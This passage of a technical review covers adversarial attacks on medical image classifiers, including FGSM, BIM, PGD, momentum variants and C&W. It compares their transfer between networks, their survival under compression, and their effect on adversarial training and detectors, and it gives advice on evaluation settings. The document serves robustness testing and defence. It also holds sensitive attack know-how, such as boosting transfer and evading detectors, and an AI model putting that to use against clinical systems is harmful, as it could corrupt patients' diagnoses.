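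None of these experiments used medical images, so their percentages can't be carried over to X-rays or retinal scans, but they give a reason for caution about medical tests that use tiny changes. When Kurakin and colleagues photographed images altered by two grey levels, the smallest change they tried, most of BIM's successful attacks stopped working. The medical classifiers tested by Ma and colleagues failed at one grey level or less, on images already cropped to the network's input size. Changes that small might not survive resizing or lossy compression on the way to the network.

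Whether an adversarial change has to survive image processing depends on when the attacker makes it. If a dermatologist alters the file after taking the picture, the change only has to survive what the insurer's software does to the file. If the insurer photographed a printed film, the change would have to survive that as well. Finlayson and colleagues argue that medical images are easier to attack than those used by self-driving cars, because clinics take images with fixed positioning and exposure. This is plausible, but they didn't test it with a camera.

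An attacker can also design adversarial examples to survive image processing. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites examples that survive JPEG compression and concludes that compression is an inadequate defence. Light compression often fails to stop the attack, while heavy compression makes the classifier less accurate on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues' finding that BIM survived poorly therefore applies to ordinary BIM, which made no allowance for the printer or the camera.

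### Why a strong attack can transfer badly

An adversarial example transfers when it fools a model other than the one it was computed for. Transfer matters because someone without access to a hospital's classifier can train a substitute, compute adversarial examples for it, and submit them to the hospital's classifier. This can work because networks trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes. The boundaries aren't identical, though, so an attack fitted closely to one network's boundary may depend on details that the other's lacks.

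The two-pixel classifier can show this as well. Its margin was 0.4 − a − 0.2b + 1.5ab. Suppose a second classifier has learned something similar but without the product term, so that its margin is 0.4 − 0.5a − 0.2b. The table gives both margins for images computed on the first classifier, with BIM run until it reaches the corner:

| Image | Margin on first classifier | Margin on second classifier |
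|---|---|---|
| FGSM, (1, 1) | 0.7, correct | −0.3, wrong |
| BIM, (1, −1) | −1.9, wrong | 0.1, correct |

BIM lowered b to exploit the product term, which only the first classifier has. FGSM did not fool the network it was computed for but happened to fool the other one.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, measured the effect on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all their networks classified correctly. They computed attacks on Inception v3 at ε = 16, using ten steps for the iterative methods, and tried the images on three other networks. The success rates were:

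| Attack | Inception v3 (attacked directly) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| BIM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| BIM with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

BIM's transfer rate gradually fell as the number of steps rose from one to ten. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. But BIM examples computed on Inception v4 or Inception-ResNet-v2 fooled Inception v3 slightly more often than one-step FGSM examples did.

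Their remedy, MI-FGSM, adds momentum to BIM. At each step it divides the current gradient by the sum of its absolute values, adds it to a running total of earlier gradients, and moves each pixel according to the sign of the total:

total = μ · previous total + current gradient ÷ (sum of its absolute values)

With μ = 0, MI-FGSM is ordinary BIM. With μ = 1, the setting Dong and colleagues found best for transfer, every earlier gradient counts equally. If a pixel's scaled gradient is 0.03 at the first step and −0.01 at the second, BIM reverses direction, but MI-FGSM keeps going because the total is still 0.02. It is therefore less likely to follow a small change in gradient that is specific to one network. They also mention a simpler explanation, that steadier movement produces a larger overall change, which may itself improve transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced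 Momentum* (2021) describes a later variant that also collects gradients at extra points along the previous step's direction.

Attacking several networks at once improves transfer even more. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, attacked the average, and tested the images on a fourth network they had left out. BIM now transferred better than FGSM whichever network they left out, with success rates of 43.5% to 72.1%, compared with 35.9% to 45.7% for FGSM. Adding momentum raised BIM's range to between 69.6% and 87.9%. These results support the overfitting explanation, since BIM's extra steps seem to help transfer as long as they don't fit the image too closely to one network.

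The C&W attack has a confidence parameter, κ, that can be raised to improve transfer. The search then continues past the decision boundary until the wrong class's logit exceeds all others by at least κ. Carlini and Wagner tested this on two handwritten-digit networks trained on separate halves of the training data. The share of L2 adversarial examples that transferred between them rose steadily with κ, reaching nearly 100% at about 20. When the second network used defensive distillation, which had blocked earlier attacks by making the gradients vanish, κ had to be 40 for transfer to reach 100%.

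Higher confidence helped C&W examples transfer to another model, but it seemed to make BIM examples less likely to survive being photographed. This may be because the original C&W attack doesn't limit the size of the change, so it can make a larger one when κ is higher. BIM has to gain confidence within a fixed ε, perhaps through a more delicate pattern of pixel changes. This is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

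### Transfer between medical classifiers

Finlayson and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks to recognise diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.02. For the transfer test, they computed the adversarial images on a separately trained network of the same design.

They also tried an adversarial patch, a visible pattern pasted over part of the image. They optimised it over many images, positions and rotations so that it would work almost anywhere, and compared it with an ordinary patch cut from an image that the model confidently assigned to the wanted class. The classifiers' accuracies were:

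| Attack | Retina | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, transferred | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The retina and skin classifiers have identical white-box PGD scores, but the transferred images worked almost perfectly against the retina classifier and much less reliably against the skin classifier. Accuracy understates the damage to the skin classifier, whose AUC fell from 85.8% on clean images to 7.1% under the transferred attack, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

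This was an easy case for the attacker because the substitute had the same architecture as the target. A real attacker might have to guess the architecture. The experiment also left out FGSM, so we can't tell from it whether the extra steps helped or hindered transfer.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between architectures in *LatAtk*. Their attack, also called LatAtk, trains a second network to generate perturbations confined to the lesion. This network is trained to disrupt the image features the classifier relies on most while keeping the visible texture intact. They ran LatAtk and six older attacks on VGG16, ResNet-50, DenseNet and Inception v3, using one dataset of skin lesion images and one of retinal photographs.

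BIM was not among the six, so PGD is the nearest substitute. Averaging Li and colleagues' results over the 12 pairs of different networks gives these transfer success rates:

| Attack | Skin, 7 classes | Skin, 2 classes | Retina, 5 classes | Retina, 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 19.0% | 22.6% | 78.2% | 80.7% |
| PGD | 23.5% | 34.4% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| C&W | 24.8% | 15.9% | 73.8% | 80.6% |
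| MI-FGSM | 35.4% | 35.2% | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| LatAtk | 56.9% | 38.1% | 90.0% | 87.4% |

LatAtk transferred best on average on all four tasks, but the ranking of the older attacks varied. PGD beat FGSM on three tasks and lost on the fourth. Even on the five-class retinal task, where PGD was slightly ahead on average, FGSM transferred better for five of the 12 pairs. Momentum gave a clear advantage over PGD only on the seven-class skin task. The choice of images affected transfer far more than the choice among the older attacks.

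Li and colleagues count an attack as successful when the target network misclassifies the altered image, even if it also misclassified the clean one. Their seven-class skin networks already misclassified 9% to 13% of clean images, so some of FGSM's 19.0% probably comes from these existing errors rather than from transfer. The paper also gives the budget as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, which on a scale from 0 to 1 are about 3 and 26 grey levels. The table above omits VMI-FGSM, another momentum variant, because its skin results for a given target are mostly the same number whichever network the attack used, which looks like a mistake.

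*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, April 2026), a larger study, includes BIM under the name I-FGSM. It tested seven attacks on four convolutional networks and three vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The attacks altered tissue slides, skin lesion images, retinal images and chest X-rays, with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. In the white-box tests, BIM and the other iterative attacks on single networks succeeded at least 97.7% of the time, compared with 91.5% for FGSM. When transferred to other networks, all six single-network attacks, including FGSM and BIM, succeeded 80.5% to 81.4% of the time.

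BIM lost its white-box advantage on transfer, but this result is hard to interpret because Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet "without fine-tuning", which had never learned the medical tasks. A classifier guessing among seven kinds of skin lesion would be wrong about 86% of the time with no attack. The paper gives no error rate for clean images. Raising the perturbation budget sixteenfold hardly changed the results, with transfer success between convolutional networks staying between 75.5% and 79.0%. The researchers conclude that attack success has little to do with the size of the change, but a simpler explanation is that the networks were already wrong about most of the images.

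The study's seventh attack combined gradients from several networks and reached 92.3% in the transfer setting. That result is doubtful too, because the combination apparently included the target network, whereas Dong and colleagues excluded the target network from theirs. The study also tested transfer only among convolutional networks or among transformers, not between the two.

### What a white-box score means for an outsider

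If BIM reduces a classifier's accuracy to zero, every image has an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. This white-box score doesn't measure how likely an attacker without the classifier's gradients is to find one. Finlayson and colleagues' retinal and skin classifiers both fell to zero accuracy under white-box PGD, but the same kind of attack from a substitute network reduced the retinal classifier to 0.01% accuracy and the skin classifier only to 37.9%.

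Poor transfer of BIM examples isn't good evidence of safety either. An outsider could add momentum, attack several substitute models together or raise κ, and these changes greatly improved transfer on photographs and digits. To measure its exposure to outsiders, a hospital would have to test those attacks separately, using substitutes that an outsider could plausibly build and putting the images through the same resizing and compression as real scans.

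A classifier that scores well against a white-box attack may still be fooled by images transferred from another model, because real attacks miss some adversarial examples. If a perfect white-box search found none, no transferred image within the same budget could succeed, since the search would already have covered it. Direct attacks on the distilled digit network failed, but images computed on an ordinary network fooled it.

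## Which defences and detectors hold up when FGSM is replaced?

Adversarial training with PGD keeps much of its benefit when a tester replaces FGSM with an iterative or C&W attack. Defences tested only with FGSM lack such evidence, and one of them, distillation, has already failed a harder test. Detectors flag attacked images instead of classifying them correctly. In medical tests they have often recognised iterative attacks as well as FGSM, but those attacks were not designed to avoid detection.

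### Why training on FGSM images isn't enough

Adversarial training attacks the training images and then adjusts the network's weights so that it classifies the altered images correctly. Ideally, it would find the weights that minimise

average over training images of ( largest loss within the budget )

Nobody can compute that largest loss for a real network, so training uses the loss found by an attack instead. With FGSM, training lowers the loss on only one altered version of each image.

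The two-pixel classifier shows why this may not help. Its margin is 0.4 − a − 0.2b + 1.5ab, so it has four weights: 0.4, −1, −0.2 and 1.5. FGSM steps to (1, 1), where the classifier is right, while BIM finds a clear error at (1, −1). Training on an image shifts each weight in whichever direction raises the margin there. At (1, 1), that means raising all four. At (1, −1), it means raising the first two and lowering the others. The table gives the margin at each corner of the budget:

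| Training | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | −1.9 | −0.3 | 3.1 |
| On FGSM's image, shifting weights by 0.1 | 1.1 | −1.9 | −0.3 | 3.1 |
| On BIM's image instead, shifting weights by 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 3.1 |
| Then on BIM's new image, shifting weights by 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

Training on the FGSM image makes the classifier more confident where it was already right and leaves both errors unchanged. Training on the BIM image corrects the error at (1, −1). If BIM then attacks the updated classifier, it reaches the other error at (−1, 1), so adversarial training has to recompute its attacks as the weights change. After the last update, no change within the budget fools the classifier, because this margin is always lowest at a corner.

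A real network has to achieve this for thousands of images with the same weights, which usually lowers its accuracy somewhat on clean images. Adversarial training also takes more computation, because PGD has to generate a new attack on each image before training can update the weights. *Dynamic Perturbation-Adaptive Adversarial Training on Medical Image Classification* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at 2 to 10 times that of ordinary training.

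They also state that networks trained on FGSM images can't withstand iterative attacks, but they give no measurements. The best evidence is Kurakin and colleagues' test on photographs, where training against a one-step attack gave Inception v3 no protection from BIM. The medical studies that ran iterative attacks on adversarially trained networks had trained them with PGD.

### What PGD training achieves on medical images

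The oncology experiment with CT, mammography and brain MRI trained VGG16 on batches of half clean and half PGD images. Accuracy under attack rose by up to 42.9 percentage points on CT, 35.7 on mammography and 73.2 on MRI. Adding these gains to the undefended models' lowest accuracies shows that the adversarially trained models reached at least 68%, 59% and 79% at the perturbation budgets where they gained most. The gains shrank at larger budgets.

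If the perturbations used in training were too small, the model gained little robustness, and if they were too large, it failed to learn and did badly even on clean images. The experiment tested FGSM, BIM and PGD but not C&W.

*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* includes a benchmark that covers all the main attacks. It compares an ordinary ResNet-18 with five adversarially trained versions. PGD-AT is the basic method, and TRADES, MART, HAT and MPAdvT are variations on it, the last designed for diagnostic networks. These are the accuracies for skin images in two classes at ε = 8/255, with C&W in its budgeted L∞ form:

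| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.9% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| PGD-AT | 61.2% | 39.6% | 35.1% | 36.3% |
| TRADES | 62.3% | 33.1% | 21.5% | 21.9% |
| MART | 61.1% | 40.9% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| MPAdvT | 61.2% | 40.3% | 38.0% | 37.4% |
| HAT | 68.6% | 37.5% | 25.7% | 26.5% |

Under FGSM, the network trained with TRADES did slightly worse than the ordinary one, but under C&W it did almost 20 points better. Testing only with FGSM can therefore make a working defence look useless, because it makes the undefended network look stronger than it is. The best defence also depended on the attack, with MART first under FGSM and MPAdvT first under both PGD and C&W.

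On the ordinary network, PGD left 12.8% accuracy and C&W only 2.1%, a rare medical case in which the C&W loss made a large difference. On a two-class task, this margin loss and cross-entropy should lead an attack to take the same steps. Vanishing cross-entropy gradients could explain the gap, although the two attacks may also have had different settings. Square Attack, which uses the network's outputs but no gradients, left 2.9%, so PGD missed many adversarial examples.

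The same benchmark graded diabetic eye disease in four classes, using 240 test images:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0% | 20.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-AT | 46.7% | 35.8% | 30.0% | 27.9% |
| TRADES | 44.6% | 19.2% | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| MART | 42.5% | 39.2% | 37.1% | 36.3% |
| MPAdvT | 47.3% | 37.7% | 34.3% | 30.8% |
| HAT | 46.7% | 13.3% | 11.3% | 7.9% |

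FGSM again ranked the ordinary network above some of the trained ones. It reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 20.4% here, compared with 9.2% at half the budget. A larger budget can't make the best possible attack weaker, because it still permits every smaller change. But FGSM always uses the full budget, so it can overshoot a change that would fool the network and produce an image the network classifies correctly.

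HAT's result shows that even a C&W test can overestimate robustness. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced the HAT network's accuracy to 6.3%, lower than either PGD or C&W did, and AutoAttack reduced it to 1.7%. An attack without gradients shouldn't beat attacks that use them unless the gradients are misleading, so some of HAT's apparent robustness probably came from gradient masking.

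HAT's poor result with ResNet-18 isn't enough reason to dismiss it. On the same retinal task, HAT kept 45.8% under C&W with the much larger Wide-ResNet-28-10 and 28.2% with the lightweight MobileNetV2, both among the best results for their network. Because HAT worked on both a larger and a smaller network, network size can't easily explain the ResNet-18 result, and something may have gone wrong in that training run.

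MART's results need a different check, an AUC, to show whether the network could still tell diseased eyes from healthy ones. When the benchmark reduced the retinal task to two classes, the MART network had 55.0% accuracy on clean images and 49.2% under C&W, the highest attacked accuracy of the six. But 55% is little better than random guessing, and a network that gives almost every image the same label also resists attack well because it barely responds to the image.

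Replacing PGD with C&W lowered the scores of the adversarially trained Wide-ResNet and MobileNetV2 networks in all 20 comparisons, but only by 1.2 to 3.6 points. Wide-ResNet, the larger network, was more robust on both retinal and skin images. Rodriguez and colleagues had found that larger networks tended to be less robust, but they tested networks without adversarial training. Extra capacity may improve robustness only when networks are trained on attacked images.

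Adversarial training doesn't always make a network worse on clean images. For chest X-rays with 14 possible findings, the survey reports a clean AUC of 71.0% after ordinary training and 73.6% after PGD training at ε = 4/255. Under a PGD attack at 8/255, the AUC was 11.7% for the ordinary network and 30.4% for the PGD-trained one, which still ranked diseased images below healthy ones more often than not. PGD training at 8/255 raised the AUC under attack to 35.5%, with a clean AUC of 71.4%.

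The survey concludes that the robustness of adversarially trained versions of CLIP carries over effectively to new collections of images, which is more optimistic than its results justify. After adversarial training on one collection of chest X-rays, the best version had an AUC of 86.6% on clean images from a second collection and 69.4% under 20 steps of PGD. On a third collection, PadChest, which covers 192 diseases, its AUC fell from 62.7% to 50.5%, no better than guessing.

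### Adapting the perturbation to each image

Li and colleagues tried to reduce the drop in clean accuracy with DPAAT, a method that gives each training image its own perturbation budget. DPAAT first attacks every image with the same budget and records how much its loss rises. It then shrinks the perturbation for images whose loss rises more than the batch average and enlarges it for those whose loss rises less. With a starting budget of 0.3 and an average rise of 1.0, an image whose loss rises by 1.5 would get 0.15, and one whose loss rises by 0.5 would get 0.45. DPAAT also penalises differences between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image.

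They compared DPAAT with training on attacked images only (AT), training on clean and attacked images together (SAT), and an earlier adaptive method (AMAT). The task was to distinguish melanoma, benign keratosis and ordinary moles, with 800 training and 299 test images per class. Training used seven steps of PGD with an L2 budget. Li and colleagues report these average accuracies for six networks:

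| Training | Clean | FGSM | BIM, 10 steps | BIM, 20 steps | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.96% | 55.15% | 2.36% | 0.41% | 12.20% |
| AT | 69.12% | 68.03% | 56.56% | 51.56% | 62.25% |
| SAT | 70.19% | 68.38% | 54.00% | 44.09% | 59.80% |
| AMAT | 69.73% | 68.28% | 55.75% | 48.22% | 61.84% |
| DPAAT | 70.71% | 69.81% | 60.31% | 54.42% | 64.70% |

The four defences' accuracies lie within two points of one another under FGSM, but they span more than ten points under 20-step BIM. SAT is slightly more accurate than AT under FGSM but 7.5 points less accurate under 20-step BIM.

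DPAAT did best under every attack shown, but the BIM results may overstate its robustness. Its accuracy under BIM fell by almost six points when the number of steps rose from 10 to 20, so 10 steps were too few and 20 may be too few as well. PGD gave the same result with 20 steps as with 50. Li and colleagues suggest that BIM behaves differently because it measures changes with the L∞ norm. They didn't run C&W, so DPAAT may have weaknesses that only a logit-based loss would expose.

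### Defences tested only with FGSM

Yenumala, Zhang and Lo, in *Towards More Robust and Scalable Deep Learning Systems for Medical Image Analysis*, tested two defences with FGSM alone. They adapted three networks already trained on photographs to small MedMNIST images of breast tissue, chests, skin and retinas. One defence continued training on FGSM images at ε = 0.001. The other was knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from the class probabilities of a larger one, here DenseNet121. The test budgets went up to 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels. These are the results for the two datasets on which they tried both defences:

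| Images | Model | Clean | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCT | Original DenseNet121 | 77.78% | 65.52% | 46.39% | 34.40% |
| OCT | Trained on FGSM images | 75.29% | 71.79% | 64.98% | 58.07% |
| OCT | Distilled | 78.69% | 78.36% | 77.81% | 77.13% |
| Skin | Original DenseNet121 | 72.82% | 65.64% | 56.41% | 51.07% |
| Skin | Trained on FGSM images | 72.92% | 70.02% | 67.58% | 63.44% |
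| Skin | Distilled | 68.98% | 68.98% | 68.83% | 68.73% |

The distilled models look almost immune. On OCT, the distilled model lost less than two points at the largest budget, compared with 43 for the original, without losing clean accuracy. Yenumala and colleagues conclude that distillation is highly effective, especially for large datasets.

Vanishing gradients would also produce a nearly flat row of results, because FGSM doesn't change an image whose gradient is exactly zero. Defensive distillation appeared to work because of this effect until the C&W attacks broke it. FGSM kept failing against distilled networks even after Carlini and Wagner had restored the gradients, so a distilled network could pass an FGSM test without being robust.

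Yenumala and colleagues may not have attacked the distilled networks directly. They describe making the altered test images for the original networks and then evaluating the defended networks on "the clean and perturbed data". If they reused those images, the experiment tested whether attacks on DenseNet121 transfer to a smaller network, and poor transfer is weak evidence of robustness.

Some of the models trained on FGSM images have a similar problem. On breast ultrasound, MobileNetV2 trained this way was more accurate under FGSM at ε = 0.003 (75.00%) than on clean images (71.79%). This could be the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found in Inception v3. A simpler possibility is that the network classifies nearly everything as benign. In the training set, 399 of 546 images were normal or benign, so a network that always predicted benign would be right about 73% of the time.

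The experiment supports the narrow claim that the defended networks handled one-step changes of up to about 1.3 grey levels better than the originals. It doesn't show that BIM or C&W would fail at the same budget. A tester could check this by computing BIM directly on each defended network, once with cross-entropy and once with the margin loss, and running the original C&W L2 attack on the distilled networks. Yenumala and colleagues recommend stronger attacks for future work.

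The survey also cites a study of brain tumour outlines on MRI in which defensive distillation did better than adversarial training. That study also used FGSM as the attack.

### A clinical security audit from 2026

FGSM is still central to some work on clinical models. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) tested whether AI agents could carry out a written security audit on their own. The audited models predict from tables of numbers, not images. One set uses 30 measurements from each breast biopsy, and the other uses age, sex and vital signs from intensive care.

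The audit scores each model out of 100. Resistance to FGSM makes up 35% of the score. Another 25% depends on whether an attacker can tell which patients' records were in the training data, 20% on how well predicted probabilities match actual outcomes, and 20% on how many small steps towards a case of the opposite class it takes to change the prediction. FGSM is the only gradient-based attack in the audit, although Eniolade notes that PGD is stronger and that C&W exposed many ineffective defences.

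The model with the strongest defence was trained on FGSM-altered data and then had a perfect FGSM result on both datasets. On the biopsy data, its total score was 90.41, above the 80 required for the verdict "PRODUCTION". That verdict depends heavily on FGSM, because the total would drop below 80 if the FGSM component fell from 1.0 to below about 0.70.

The model is also a collection of decision trees, which have no useful gradients, so the audit computes FGSM on a logistic regression model and tests whether the altered data fool the trees. Eniolade acknowledges that the perfect result could mean either that the defence worked or that the logistic regression model never provided a useful direction of attack.

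Given enough steps, BIM produces the same adversarial image as FGSM on a linear model such as logistic regression, so replacing FGSM with BIM wouldn't settle the question. The audit would need a substitute model that behaves more like the real one, or an attack that uses the real model's outputs directly.

Two of the three AI agents completed all 18 audits correctly. Agents this reliable could make such audits much cheaper, but they would also repeat the reliance on FGSM. The benchmark contains no images, so it is evidence of current practice in clinical security testing more broadly, not of how often people audit image classifiers with FGSM.

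### Can a detector recognise the stronger attacks?

A detector labels each incoming image as clean or attacked, without changing the classifier, so that a clinic can set suspicious images aside. Ma and colleagues built several for their retinal, chest and skin classifiers. The simplest used the classifier's deep features, which are the values in its second-to-last dense layer. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks attacked images above clean ones, was above 98% against all four attacks on all three datasets.

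The skin images were generally the hardest for the detectors:

| Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | C&W (budgeted L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep features | 98.65% | 99.77% | 99.48% | 99.78% |
| Rounded deep features | 86.53% | 89.27% | 95.45% | 93.92% |
| Kernel density | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 64.83% | 95.37% | 92.72% | 95.90% |

Kernel density measures how closely an image's features resemble those of training images from the same class. Local intrinsic dimensionality is calculated from the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours at every layer of the network.

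In these tests, no attack was harder to detect than FGSM, whichever detector or dataset was used. Iterative attacks probably push the features further into the wrong class, which fools the classifier more thoroughly but also makes the image more unusual. The original C&W L2 attack with κ = 0 stops just after the class changes, so it might be much harder to detect, but Ma and colleagues used only the budgeted version.

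Ma and colleagues suggest that attacks on medical images are easy to detect because the networks respond to clean scans with simple patterns in a small area. An attack disturbs those patterns and shifts the network's attention from the lesion to irrelevant parts of the image. Photographs produce more complex patterns, and similar detectors often have AUCs below 80% for FGSM or BIM attacks on photographs.

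Detectors trained on only FGSM or only PGD images detected all the other attacks with AUCs of 100%. This is encouraging, but the AUCs are probably inflated because Ma and colleagues trained and tested these detectors on versions of the same images. With separate images, the skin detector had an AUC of 98.65% when trained and tested on FGSM. Training on PGD instead should have made FGSM harder to detect, but the AUC was 100%, presumably because the training data had included the clean images.

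A detector with an excellent AUC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose one scan in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches every attack but also flags 1% of clean scans. About 10 of every 11 alarms would be false.

Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models for Cancer Imaging*, compared five detectors on lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI. Two were image networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, that learned to recognise attacked images directly. The others applied simpler methods to features from a DenseNet. All five trained on BIM images. The table gives the accuracy of three of them on a mixture of clean and attacked images at ε = 0.004:

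| Images | Detector | FGSM | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | ResNet-50 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| CT | DenseNet-121 | 99.0% | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| CT | Random forest | 93.9% | 90.6% | 81.2% |
| Mammography | ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Mammography | DenseNet-121 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Mammography | Random forest | 58.8% | 67.1% | 61.7% |
| MRI | ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
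| MRI | DenseNet-121 | 90.0% | 80.5% | 75.8% |
| MRI | Random forest | 96.5% | 86.9% | 70.9% |

In Joel and colleagues' tests, BIM was the hardest attack to detect for 11 of the 15 combinations of detector and dataset, even though the detectors had been trained on it. Ma and colleagues' results may differ because their detectors examined the attacked classifier's own features, which an iterative attack distorts strongly. Joel and colleagues used separate networks, which presumably respond more to the altered pixels, and BIM usually changes those less than FGSM does.

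Detection got worse as the changes got smaller. Joel and colleagues consider this less serious because smaller changes also do less damage. But at ε = 0.004, attacks already fooled the MRI classifier on nearly every image, while the DenseNet detector was right only 75.8% of the time under BIM. An attacker could therefore make changes large enough to fool the classifier but small enough to often get past that detector.

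They also compared detection with adversarial training, using equal numbers of clean and BIM images. These are the diagnostic accuracies:

| Defence | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.58% | 50.18% | 50.00% |
| Detection | 75.63% | 76.43% | 74.07% |
| Adversarial training | 75.76% | 66.61% | 87.88% |
| Both | 77.59% | 70.36% | 79.99% |

The first row is close to 50% because BIM reversed nearly every answer, so the model got about one image right in each pair of clean and attacked images. Detection and adversarial training have similar scores on CT, but the scores measure different things. The detection score excludes attacked images that the detector catches, though those patients still need a diagnosis. A perfect detector would therefore restore the model's clean accuracy, as the detector did on mammograms. An adversarially trained model has to classify the attacked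 images too. Its test may have been easier than it looks, because Joel and colleagues appear to have reused attacked images computed on the undefended model.

Both detection studies used attacks designed to fool the classifier but not the detector. Later attacks designed to evade such detectors lowered their performance.

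## How should the attacks be set up and reported for medical images?

Two testers can run BIM on the same chest X-ray classifier at the same ε and report different accuracies if only one normalises the pixels first or stops after ten steps. The C&W attack has more settings than BIM. Its original version returns a distance for each image, so a tester has to convert the results before comparing them with BIM's.

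### Settings for BIM

An ε is meaningful only with a pixel scale, and grey levels of the stored image are the easiest scale to compare across papers. A tester should run several values of ε, from about one grey level, where undefended medical classifiers tend to fail, up to a value large enough to defeat any classifier. With ε at half the pixel range, an attack can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier would then give every patient the same answer, so its accuracy couldn't exceed the share of the most common class. If the measured accuracy is higher than that, the attack isn't working properly.

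The step size has to change with ε. By default, Torchattacks, a Python library of attacks, runs BIM with ε = 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255. If a tester lowers ε to 1/255 for medical images but leaves the step size alone, each step is twice ε. Every step then moves each pixel value to one of its two limits, and BIM loses the gradual changes of direction that make it stronger than FGSM. Steps can also be too small, since ten steps of ε/20 can move a pixel value by only ε/2. A reasonable starting point is 40 steps of ε/10, which is enough for a pixel value to cross its permitted range twice.

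The tester should then keep doubling the number of steps, with the step size fixed, until accuracy stops falling. Under Ma and colleagues' rule, the step size is ε divided by the number of steps, so adding steps does not increase the total distance a pixel value can move.

Accuracy that rises as the budget grows is a sign that the attack is too weak. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues found that accuracy on the top-ranked finding under 25-step PGD rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as they increased the budget. They suspect that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space. At ε = 0.5/255, using 5, 10, 25 or 50 steps had made little difference, so a convergence check at one budget doesn't show that the attack will converge at a larger one.

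### Settings for C&W

A paper should first state which attack "C&W" refers to, because the name can mean the original L2 attack, the original L∞ attack, or PGD with the margin loss. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the library that Nicolae and colleagues describe, has another version called C&W L∞. It takes a fixed ε and uses a tanh substitution to keep each pixel value within ε of the original.

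The confidence parameter κ should be 0 when the aim is to find the smallest change, and distances found with different κ values aren't comparable.

"0% accuracy under C&W" means little without the perturbation size, because the original attack doesn't limit how much it can change an image. With a large enough c, it can defeat even a robust classifier by making changes that anyone could see.

An implementation that fixes c has the opposite problem. If the classifier is right about an image by a margin of m, the attack's objective is c · m for the unchanged image and d² for a misclassified version at L2 distance d. A search that found the exact minimum would therefore never choose an error with d² greater than c · m. With c = 1, it would ignore every error farther away than 2 when the margin is 4, and every error farther away than 3 when the margin is 9. The fixed c sets an unstated distance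 limit that differs from image to image, and multiplying all the logits by 100 would make that limit ten times larger without changing any diagnosis.

The right value of c also depends on the pixel scale. On a scale from 0 to 255, the squared distance is 65,025 times what it is on a scale from 0 to 1, so c has to be 65,025 times larger to give the same result. The robustness-testing library Perceptron corrects for this by dividing the distance term by the pixel range, which Carlini and Wagner's own code doesn't do.

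The tester checks convergence much as with BIM, but tracks the distance from the original image instead of accuracy. If doubling the number of steps or trying more values of c finds misclassified images noticeably closer to the originals, the first search stopped too early and made the classifier look more robust than it is.

### From distances to an accuracy curve

Suppose a tester runs the original C&W L∞ attack on ten scans, rounds the results to whole grey levels and gets these distances:

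0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 6, 14

The two zeros are scans that the classifier already got wrong. At any budget, the classifier withstands the attack on the scans whose distance is greater than that budget. Counting them gives an accuracy curve, which the tester can compare with separate BIM runs:

| Budget (grey levels) | Scans with a greater C&W distance | Accuracy from C&W | Accuracy under BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
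| 0 | 8 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 5 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 4 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 8 | 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 16 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

In this invented example, C&W is stronger at a budget of one grey level, and BIM is stronger at four and eight. Neither attack found every error, so the tester should count a scan as robust at a given budget only if both attacks failed on it.

If an attack finds no error for a scan, that scan should stay in the curve as correct at every budget tested. Dropping it would make the classifier look weaker.

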